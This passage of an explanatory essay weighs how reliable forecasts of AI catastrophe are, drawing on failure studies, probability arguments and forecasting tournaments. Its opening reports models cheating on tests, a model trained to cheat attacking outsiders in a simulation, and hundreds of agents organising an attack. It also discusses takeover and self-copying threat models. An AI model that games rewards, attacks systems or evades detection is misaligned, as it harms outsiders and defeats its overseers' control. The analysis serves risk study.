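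Reward hacking may still partly explain the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and tried it on eight of its released models, none of which attacked. A version of one model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. Amodei and colleagues had predicted the cheating, but when they discussed it, they did not suggest that a system rewarded for cheating on tests would become more willing to attack outsiders.

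### Chatbots and vulnerable users

People warned that chatbots could affect users' mental health before such cases became widely known. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that even short exposure to a simple program could bring on delusional thinking in normal people. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, and he proposed a likely cause.

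Reports of such cases followed. The AI and Society Lab at Princeton's *Executive Summary* says that some people who treat chatbots as if they were human are showing delusional thinking or having psychotic breaks. It does not give their number or estimate how many would have become ill anyway. Bereaved families have also sued chatbot companies, including OpenAI in 2025, alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. A court still has to decide whether they did.

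Østergaard was therefore right to warn that such cases would occur, but it is less clear how often chatbots cause them. Model developers seem to have paid little attention to this kind of harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected the risks that developers list when they publish models on Hugging Face. Over-reliance on AI, a category that includes the tendency to treat models as people, made up 0.6% of those risks, compared with 7% of the risks in a large collection from the research literature.

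### The scorecard

| Prediction | Who and when | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking becomes more common as systems grow more complex | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Models from several developers cheated on tests in 2025 and 2026 | Foreseen |
| A system harms things unrelated to its task | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Mythos 5's software reached a company it did not know existed | Foreseen |
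| A system misreads unfamiliar surroundings and does harm unknowingly | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Models treated the real internet as a simulation, but one discounted strong evidence | Partly foreseen |
| AI failures become more frequent and more serious | Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016 | Recorded incidents doubled, but so many more people used AI that the rate is unknown | Partly foreseen |
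| Systems with different goals all seek resources and survival | Omohundro, 2008 | Mythos 5 sought money for its task; no sign that it sought survival | Partly foreseen |
| Chatbots feed delusions in people prone to psychosis | Østergaard, 2023 | Reported cases, frequency unknown | Foreseen, but developers paid it little attention |
| A test environment wrongly connected to the internet leads to real break-ins | Neither 2016 paper | Four incidents at Anthropic | Missed |
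| Hundreds of agents organise an attack together | Neither 2016 paper | The attack on Hugging Face | Missed |

This table can't give a reliable success rate. People still read *Concrete Problems* partly because its predictions turned out well, and they have forgotten many worse predictions from the same period. *Concrete Problems* also warns that a system might coerce or harm the person who controls its reward, which has not happened in any of these incidents. The two misses come from the most serious incidents of a single summer, while successes from quieter years are easier to overlook.

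Researchers foresaw general patterns of failure but missed the particular ways those failures came about. A reader who took the 2016 paper seriously would have expected capable models to cheat and misread their situation, but would not have known to check one company's network settings.

### What researchers and developers list

The scorecard covers a few well-known predictions. Other studies have examined what large numbers of researchers and developers think could go wrong with their own work.

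In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors to describe the possible misuse of their research and what would happen if it failed. Boyarskaya and colleagues read these statements in 35 papers. Many authors assessed only their technical contribution, left the ethics to whoever might use it, or treated the statement as a sales pitch. Some considered only war or mass disaster and overlooked harm to individuals, especially vulnerable ones. One paper said that a failure of its method "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Others did better, naming several groups who might suffer or admitting they could not tell.

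Boyarskaya and colleagues call this a failure of imagination, using Clarke's phrase. Lack of imagination may be part of the cause, but an author who writes a sales pitch may just want the paper to look good. The study describes common themes without counting them, so it does not show how typical the worst statements were.

Rao and colleagues used the same seven categories to sort about 37,000 mentions of risk by developers, 967 risks from the research literature, and the 869 incidents in the database. The table shows five of those categories.

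| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories, technical failures and bias or toxic content, together made up about 81% of the risks developers mentioned and 51% of the incidents. Of some 461,000 model descriptions, only 14% had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing useful, usually because the developer had left the standard template blank.

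Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The gap for malicious use is large among developers but only about five percentage points among researchers, and some of the researchers' gap may come from the method. People sorted the researchers' risks by hand, while a language model sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried that model on the researchers' 967 risks, it put 32 into malicious use that people had placed elsewhere. If it did so at a similar rate with the incidents, that could account for up to about three of the five points.

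The recorded incidents are also an incomplete guide to which risks deserve attention. The database depends on the news, which seldom reports slow harm such as rising inequality, and it includes only past incidents, while a list of risks should include some that have never happened. In January 2025, the category for AI pursuing its own goals held less than 1% of incidents, so a researcher who divided their attention in proportion to the record would have given almost none to this behaviour, which made headlines the next year.

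Some AI failures recur even after developers have had a chance to learn of them, and Feffer and colleagues give several examples. In 2015, Google's software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and in 2021 Meta's software made a similar error. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew a chatbot that had learned hate speech, and in 2020 a South Korean company's chatbot also produced abuse. Feffer and colleagues blame ignorance of past cases, which better teaching could reduce. But the companies may have known of the risk and judged it acceptable, in which case better teaching would have changed little.

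Developers also can't rely on the public to notice problems that developers miss. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 American adults and found that most knew AI could make things up, but many were unaware of problems that start earlier, such as in the way developers collect data.

### The wrong nightmares

Zeynep Tufekci thinks the whole field is worrying about the wrong things. She argued this in a keynote to nearly 10,000 people at NeurIPS on 2 December 2025, according to *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025), from Princeton's AI and Society Lab. Her research group argues that people debate whether machines will save humanity or kill everyone, and overlook how ordinary AI could disrupt society long before either.

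Her main explanation is that people judge a new technology as a replacement for an old one. Early supporters of the car compared it with the horse and correctly expected less manure, but they did not foresee suburbs, traffic jams or wars over oil, which came only when millions of people had cars. Yin, in *Invited talk*, records another of her examples. The Catholic Church expected the printing press to help it produce more Bibles and indulgences, but the press also spread Martin Luther's attack on indulgences.

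Tufekci's group expects AI to weaken the ways people prove things to one another. A careful job application used to show the applicant's interest, and a video could support an alibi. *Are we having the wrong AI nightmares?*, from the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, says some of these mechanisms are already broken, as when a scammer clones a relative's voice. The group also expects companies to design chatbots to keep people talking and to sell access to the chatbots' powers of persuasion.

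Rao and colleagues' figures partly support this criticism. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of recorded incidents, while only 4% of developers' mentions concerned malicious use of any kind. But researchers gave more space to social and economic harm than to malicious use, so the criticism applies more to developers and public debate than to published research.

The historical examples are weaker evidence because Tufekci chose cases in which early observers were wrong, and cases in which they were right would not have supported her point. Most of her examples are also things observers failed to foresee, like the 1937 panel's omissions, so they are not evidence that the extreme risks are false alarms. Tufekci's group accepts that many of those risks deserve attention.

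"Wrong nightmares" could also mean that fear of extinction leaves too little attention for other harms, which would be a serious problem even if the fear were justified. There is a little evidence of this in the authors who thought of harm only as war or mass disaster. But the same work can help with both extinction and other harms. Amodei and colleagues deliberately wrote about practical faults rather than superintelligence, yet a method that stops a model cheating on a coding test might also make a far more capable model safer.

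The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which was greater to begin with.

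The experiments are good evidence about members of the public who read a few headlines, but they did not measure competition for funding within research groups. These groups have fixed budgets, so a laboratory that hires someone to study extinction cannot spend the same salary on someone to study scams or delusions.

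## What unforeseen failures imply for a forecast of catastrophe

Neither of the 2016 papers contained a warning that somebody would leave a test network open to the internet, or that hundreds of agents would organise an attack. Adding a danger that the forecaster left out raises the forecast, so these omissions don't support the argument, which a sceptic might make, that people who miss such failures have probably overestimated the chance of extinction too.

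### Omissions in both directions

Forecasters can also leave out things that prevent disaster. An analyst who didn't know about the backup battery would put the doorbell's chance of failure at 14% when it is really 5%.

A forecast about a whole technology can also omit what people do once they see trouble coming. The analysts who expected most Apollo astronauts to die could not count on the effort NASA made after the launch-pad fire. Someone who imagines an AI model escaping from its developer may leave out the engineer who notices and shuts it down, or the law passed after a smaller accident.

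Suppose a forecaster lists every way they can think of in which a technology could cause a catastrophe, and the probabilities add up to 2%. Unlisted dangers make the total four times as high, and unlisted safeguards would stop half of these catastrophes:

2% × 4 × ½ = 4%

The forecaster missed most of the danger and much of the protection, and the first estimate was still too low. It would have been too high only if the safeguards stopped more than three-quarters of the catastrophes. Multiplying the listed risk by four works only when that risk is small, since four times 40% is 160%. If the listed risk is 40%, the chance of escaping the listed dangers is 60%. If the unlisted dangers amount to three more sets of the same size, the chance of escaping every danger, listed and unlisted, is 0.6 to the fourth power, or about 13%, before any safeguards.

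The factor of four in this example is close to the measured ratio of total to listed risk for several new machines. Nobody has measured a similar ratio for missed safeguards against a global catastrophe. It could be large, because a society facing a slow danger may have decades to react, while a rocket crew has seconds. It would be smaller for a danger that arrives quickly or stays hidden, as many people who fear superintelligence expect it to.

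A record of missed failures casts doubt on the reasoning behind a forecast, and that doubt can be quantified. But the record doesn't show whether the forecast is too high or too low.

### When the argument may be wrong

A safety report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, point out that this is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

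P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first term of the sum covers the case where the report is right, and the second covers the case where it contains a serious mistake.

Suppose a reader thinks that one in a thousand arguments as careful as the report's has a serious flaw, and would put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand if this one did. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is about one in a billion. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

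Assuming that only one argument in a thousand is flawed may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the best journals. Another check found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most were rounding or copying errors, which would seldom change whether an experiment is judged safe, so the 11% figure is only a rough guide to how often a safety argument fails. The risk of catastrophe if the argument fails is even harder to estimate.

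The method's inventors admit that it also applies to their own argument, which could be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong, and that readers should therefore take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion figure still rises to about one in ten million.

Their main test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One argument that an American collider was safe used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk from a particular danger was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the argument was meant to rule out. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long, but nobody would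 be around to observe an Earth that had not. Their repaired version still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe, with a risk below one in a trillion per year.

Physicists also had to keep changing their safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Johnson (2017) traces the changes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams calculated that the LHC might. In a 2003 report, CERN said that any black holes would quickly evaporate, but a year later a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned new work, which appeared in 2008.

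To Johnson, a law professor, this looks as if the physicists might have chosen the conclusion first. One CERN theorist did call the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". But the 2008 work was also better than what it replaced, because it gave three arguments where one might have failed:

- Black holes should evaporate.
- Any that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago.
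- If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a million. But the same two physicists wrote all three, so the flaws may not be independent.

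### A bomb more powerful than predicted

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error caused the loss of a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. Their example of a faulty model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954.

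The Castle Bravo nuclear test produced 15 megatons, the most of any American test. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives six to seven. The designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, and that reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

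*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complicates the usual lesson that experts made a terrible mistake in a calculation they had every reason to get right. The designers' best estimate of the yield was far too low, but they had also calculated an upper limit, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within it. A message sent eleven days before the test described that limit as one "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved their crews.

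Those precautions did not protect the islanders, about 665 of whom received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet think fallout would have reached them even if the bomb's yield had matched the prediction, because a seven-megaton test that April produced a cloud of about the same height and width. The winds were also about ten degrees off the forecast, a normal error that happened to be in the wrong direction. Kunkle worked for the laboratory that designed the bomb, so he had some reason to defend its scientists, but this part of the account makes the planning look worse.

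Another test in the same series failed in the opposite direction. Designers expected the Koon device to yield about one megaton, but a design defect reduced the yield to 0.11 megatons. Both teams had missed something about how their device worked, which led one to predict less than half the true yield and the other to predict about nine times the true yield.

### The same doubt applied to a forecast of doom

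Doubt about the argument raises a very low estimate because almost any other figure would be higher. Ord and colleagues note that it lowers a very high estimate for the same reason. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the argument is sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 2%:

0.50 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.356

A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the whole argument is worthless should still put the risk at about 36%, because that doubt lowers the forecast by less than a third. The estimate would fall below 5% only if the reader gave the argument less than about a 6% chance of being sound.

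The result always lies between the forecaster's figure and the figure the reader would use without the argument. The table shows how much the result depends on the reader's figure.

| Forecast | Chance the argument is sound | Reader's fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 10% | 70% | 2% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 70% | 2% | 36% |
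| 99% | 70% | 2% | 70% |

A forecast of 10%, like Hubinger's, can move either way, whereas one near 0% or 100% can move much further in one direction than the other. If critics of the 10% forecast show that AI researchers reason badly about failure, readers who would have said 2% without it should lower their estimate, and readers who would have said 20% should raise it. The critics therefore need a separate argument that readers should start from a low estimate, such as a base rate from a suitable reference class.

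### Predicting the destination without the route

Gary Marcus objects that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, amounts to a reply. Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. He also cannot guess the chess champion Garry Kasparov's next move, but he expects Kasparov to beat a weaker grandmaster. Both predictions work because he knows what the friend and Kasparov are trying to do and believes they can do it.

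Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use similar reasoning about superintelligent AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book includes a story of how humanity dies out, but its online *Resources for Part II* say that the story is not a prediction. They explain that any detailed path becomes very unlikely after a few choices, while the outcome can be easier to predict because many paths lead to it. In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, the book gives the example of an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go.

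People have good evidence in each of these everyday cases. They have often seen ice melt, for example. One reader commented under *Belief in Intelligence* that a thermostat is just as predictable, since anyone who sets it to 20°C knows what the temperature will be without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader added that we trust Kasparov to win because of his record.

No superintelligence has a track record, and nobody has given one the goal of killing people. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to establish two things: that such a system could defeat humanity, and that almost any goal it might have would lead it to do so. The second claim extends Omohundro's argument about resources and survival. If both claims are true, being unable to name the weapon doesn't undermine the forecast, just as we can predict that a weak player will lose to Kasparov without knowing which move will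 end the game. If either is false, the examples of the airport and the ice cube don't support the forecast. Lawfare, a site about law and security, describes their thesis as unproven and lists three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

Marcus could therefore make his demand more effective by asking less about how the AI would kill people and more about the evidence for its goals and abilities.

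He would still have a point about testing. Anyone can check the prediction about Kasparov by watching him play, but nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction. Years in which nobody builds superintelligence also don't refute a forecast about what happens if someone does. A mechanism helps because it implies earlier events that people can look for. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar for any risk estimate. If the mechanism also implies how often smaller disasters should happen, researchers can compare that rate with the record. If a forecaster refuses to predict anything short of extinction, other people can't discover a mistake. That is a reason to rely less on the forecast, though it doesn't show that the risk is low.

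### The ozone hole

The chemists who warned about damage to the ozone layer knew part of how it would happen. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart. The chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

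Other scientists could check these steps separately. In the Academy of Achievement interview *Mario Molina*, Molina recalls that researchers found the gases and their breakdown products in the stratosphere. The loss of ozone itself was hard to detect because ozone levels fluctuate naturally.

In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences expected the world to lose 5–9% of its ozone over a century if CFC use continued to grow at the 1977 rate. Three years later British scientists reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had fallen by about 30%. According to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, nobody had expected a loss of that size, at that time, in that place or in that season. One percentage is a global average and the other is the loss over one region in spring, so their ratio doesn't measure the forecast's error. But the chemists had clearly missed something important,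 and Molina says the hole surprised him too.

Governments agreed in September 1987 to control CFCs. That December, Rowland (1987) wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the chemical details of the Antarctic ozone loss were "still under intensive investigation". Scientists later traced it to reactions on clouds that form in extreme cold. If governments had waited for a full explanation, they would have acted later against a danger that was already greater than predicted. A critic would have been wrong to dismiss the original warning because the scientists who gave it had not foreseen the ozone hole, since the hole showed that they had underestimated the danger.

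Rowland and Molina still had more to go on than someone who predicts an outcome without a mechanism. They knew how chlorine destroys ozone and missed only where and how fast it would happen. Ozone is a good precedent for trusting a forecast whose main cause people can test, even if details are missing, but it gives much less support to a forecast whose main cause is in dispute.

### Many steps and many paths

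Forecasters who describe how a catastrophe would happen can still combine the probabilities incorrectly. Some outcomes require several steps, so the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of those steps. Others can happen through any of several paths, and each additional path raises the total probability.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, explains that a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than it looked at the start. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last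 two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

A forecaster should multiply the chances of each step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. People find these chances hard to estimate in advance, and they avoid figures such as 95% for fear of sounding overconfident. Small errors then build up, just as the Apollo analysts' caution about each system did. Someone can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, especially if some of them aren't necessary.

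People can also forget to multiply the probabilities at all, as van Gelder (2016) notes in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*. A story with seven independent steps, each 80% likely, may sound convincing, but it has only a 21% chance of coming true.

When a forecast combines many paths to catastrophe, the usual danger is overestimating the total. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each path produces a very large total. For example, ten independent paths with a 1% chance each give a total of about 10%, but if the forecaster thinks each has a 3% chance, the total becomes about 26%. The paths may also share a requirement. If all ten require an AI that can copy itself without anyone noticing, one good detection method would block them all, so it would be a mistake to add them up as if they were independent.

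Both sides of the dispute over AI describe the same danger in a way that supports their own conclusion. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* presents Yudkowsky's case as three key steps: people build superhuman AI, it gains great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure that it uses that power well. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* instead lists several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which might be enough for AI to outperform people. *The statement IABIED is true even if the book IABIED is* treats survival as the outcome that requires many steps, because people would have to solve many different problems at once.

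A realistic forecast has both structures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance of somebody building superintelligence, and that five separate safety problems then need solving, each with an 80% chance of success. If even one remains unsolved, the AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If success on one problem says nothing about success on the others, the chance of solving all five is 33%, and the chance of catastrophe is:

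0.80 × 0.67 × 0.50 ≈ 27%

But success on one problem might be linked to success on the others, because a careful developer with plenty of time would solve all five and a reckless one would solve none. The chance of solving them all is then 80%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even though the estimate for each problem is unchanged. Saying that catastrophe could happen in many ways, or that it requires many steps, therefore settles very little until the forecaster explains how those ways or steps depend on one another.

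### How small a risk deserves attention

A reader could doubt all these forecasts and still think the danger deserves attention. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price is a philosopher and former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. He was responding to an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already causing.

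Price argues from how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An emergency department admits many people whose hearts turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court accepts the opposite error and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. If AI might kill everyone, he says, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to set the concern aside, even if they are experts. He compares *Nature*'s tone with that of the NASA official who said he was "appalled" when engineers advised against launching Challenger in the cold.

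Price takes a rough standard of acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which he says has about one serious accident in ten million flights. That standard is very demanding when combined with the formula for flawed arguments. Suppose a critic has an argument that AI poses no risk of extinction, and would put the risk at 1% if the argument were wrong. To get the total risk below one in ten million, the critic would have to be 99.999% sure of the argument, and very few arguments about the future deserve that much confidence.

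If even one careful argument in a thousand is seriously flawed, the same calculation implies that hardly any new technology with an imaginable route to disaster could meet the standard. That may be tolerable when the standard is used to choose which risks to investigate, because investigation takes fairly few resources. But using it to decide which technologies to allow would rule out many that are almost certainly safe.

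*Pascal's mugging* is the philosophical version of this objection. An unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and threatens to use magical powers to kill a quadrillion people if they refuse. The victim thinks the threat has a one in a trillion chance of being real. But a trillionth of a quadrillion is a thousand, so refusing would lead to a thousand deaths on average, and a person who decides only by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths would hand over the wallet. If the victim still refuses, the stranger can threaten more people. Anyone willing to make up a large enough number can exploit a rule that takes every tiny probability of a huge disaster seriously.

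Price accepts this as a reasonable point, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the point doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Even a reader who disputes those probabilities and discounts them heavily can be left with one far larger than the mugger's. Someone who gives Hubinger's reasoning only a 1% chance of being sound, and sees no risk otherwise, would still put the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

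Ord and colleagues address a similar worry, that their method might forbid people even to drop a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The same reasoning applies to the mugger's threat, since refusing to pay is about as likely to save the quadrillion people as to doom them. The risks from AI do not cancel as neatly, because people have described specific ways building it could go wrong. But stopping could also lead to deaths, for instance if AI would have found treatments for deadly diseases.

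*The statement IABIED is true even if the book IABIED is* argues that extraordinary precautions require only a non-negligible chance of doom, not a 99% chance. That is easy to accept for safety research, independent testing or better monitoring, since even a 0.1% risk of extinction would justify spending far more than these cost. A worldwide halt would be much more expensive and might not work, so a government considering one would need to know whether the risk was closer to 0.1% or to 30%.

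## How accurate forecasters of catastrophe are on questions that can be checked

Researchers can't score a forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2100 soon enough for the score to be useful. But people who make such forecasts also predict things like prices and test results, which researchers can score within a few years.

### Political experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who advised or commented on politics for a living to put probabilities on future events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 of them and about 80,000 forecasts. On average the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming a recent trend would continue. Experts who relied on one big theory did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality.

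IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, later ran four years of forecasting tournaments in which five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities for political and economic events (*Developing expert political judgment*, 2016). Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by picking its best performers each year and having them work together. Mellers and colleagues (2015) report that these superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, when their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had only been lucky.

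Such tournaments commonly use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a president an 80% chance of re-election, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the president wins and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if the president loses. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who is certain of the wrong outcome scores 1. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

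Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's average score under this rule. If the president's chance of winning really is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will score 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), while one who claims to be certain of victory will score 0.20.

The Brier score is much less useful for very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 3% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0009 and 0.00001. Both are close to 0, which is a perfect score. To tell the forecasters apart, a judge would need something like 100 independent questions of the same kind, and human extinction provides only one. With 100 questions, if 3% were the right probability for each, there would be only a 5% chance that no disaster happened.

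*The Probability Conflation* (2023), a paper by critics of Tetlock, notes that the hedge funds with the best records turned out to be the most vulnerable to the crash of 2008. A fund can make steady profits for years by taking on the risk of a rare, enormous loss. Similarly, a forecaster can build a fine record by always predicting that unlikely events won't happen. The hedge fund example doesn't show that superforecasters do this, but it is a good reason not to assume that accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to catastrophes.

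Tetlock thought the existing forecasting tournaments needed changing. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), he and two colleagues proposed tournaments that would still score short-range forecasts but also test ways to make progress in long-range debates.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and biological threats. Over four stages, participants refined their own forecasts and discussed them in teams.

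The organisers could pay for accuracy only on questions with answers due by 2030. For questions about later dates, they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting each other's answers. They also gave prizes for written arguments, to encourage participants to share their best reasons and persuade one another.

The questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They came closest to agreement on nuclear war and were furthest apart on AI. A summary of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute gives these medians:

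| Event caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Even the AI experts were much less worried than the Anthropic staff who spoke out in September 2026. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is at least nine times what the median AI expert gave for the 28 years to 2050. But the experts' forecasts are old, since the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared.

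After four months of argument, neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically. They think it more likely that people looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would show they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

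Several participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the announcement. One said they had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another said they had never learned much from debating in comment threads. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This suggests that the tournament was a weaker test of persuasion than one might expect from four months of discussion.

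The experts may also have been unrepresentative of their professions. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction from AI as a major concern. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which could reflect a shared outlook more than knowledge of any one technology.

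Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of the danger. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This would be a reason to trust the low forecasts if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. But the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another.

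### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. These questions were about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. It reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

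Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had failed a similar test. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

This comparison makes the forecasters look worse than they were. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the no-change rule is hard to beat on both. The same rule would have predicted AI progress very badly, and the forecasters' largest errors there came from expecting too little change. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that occurred.

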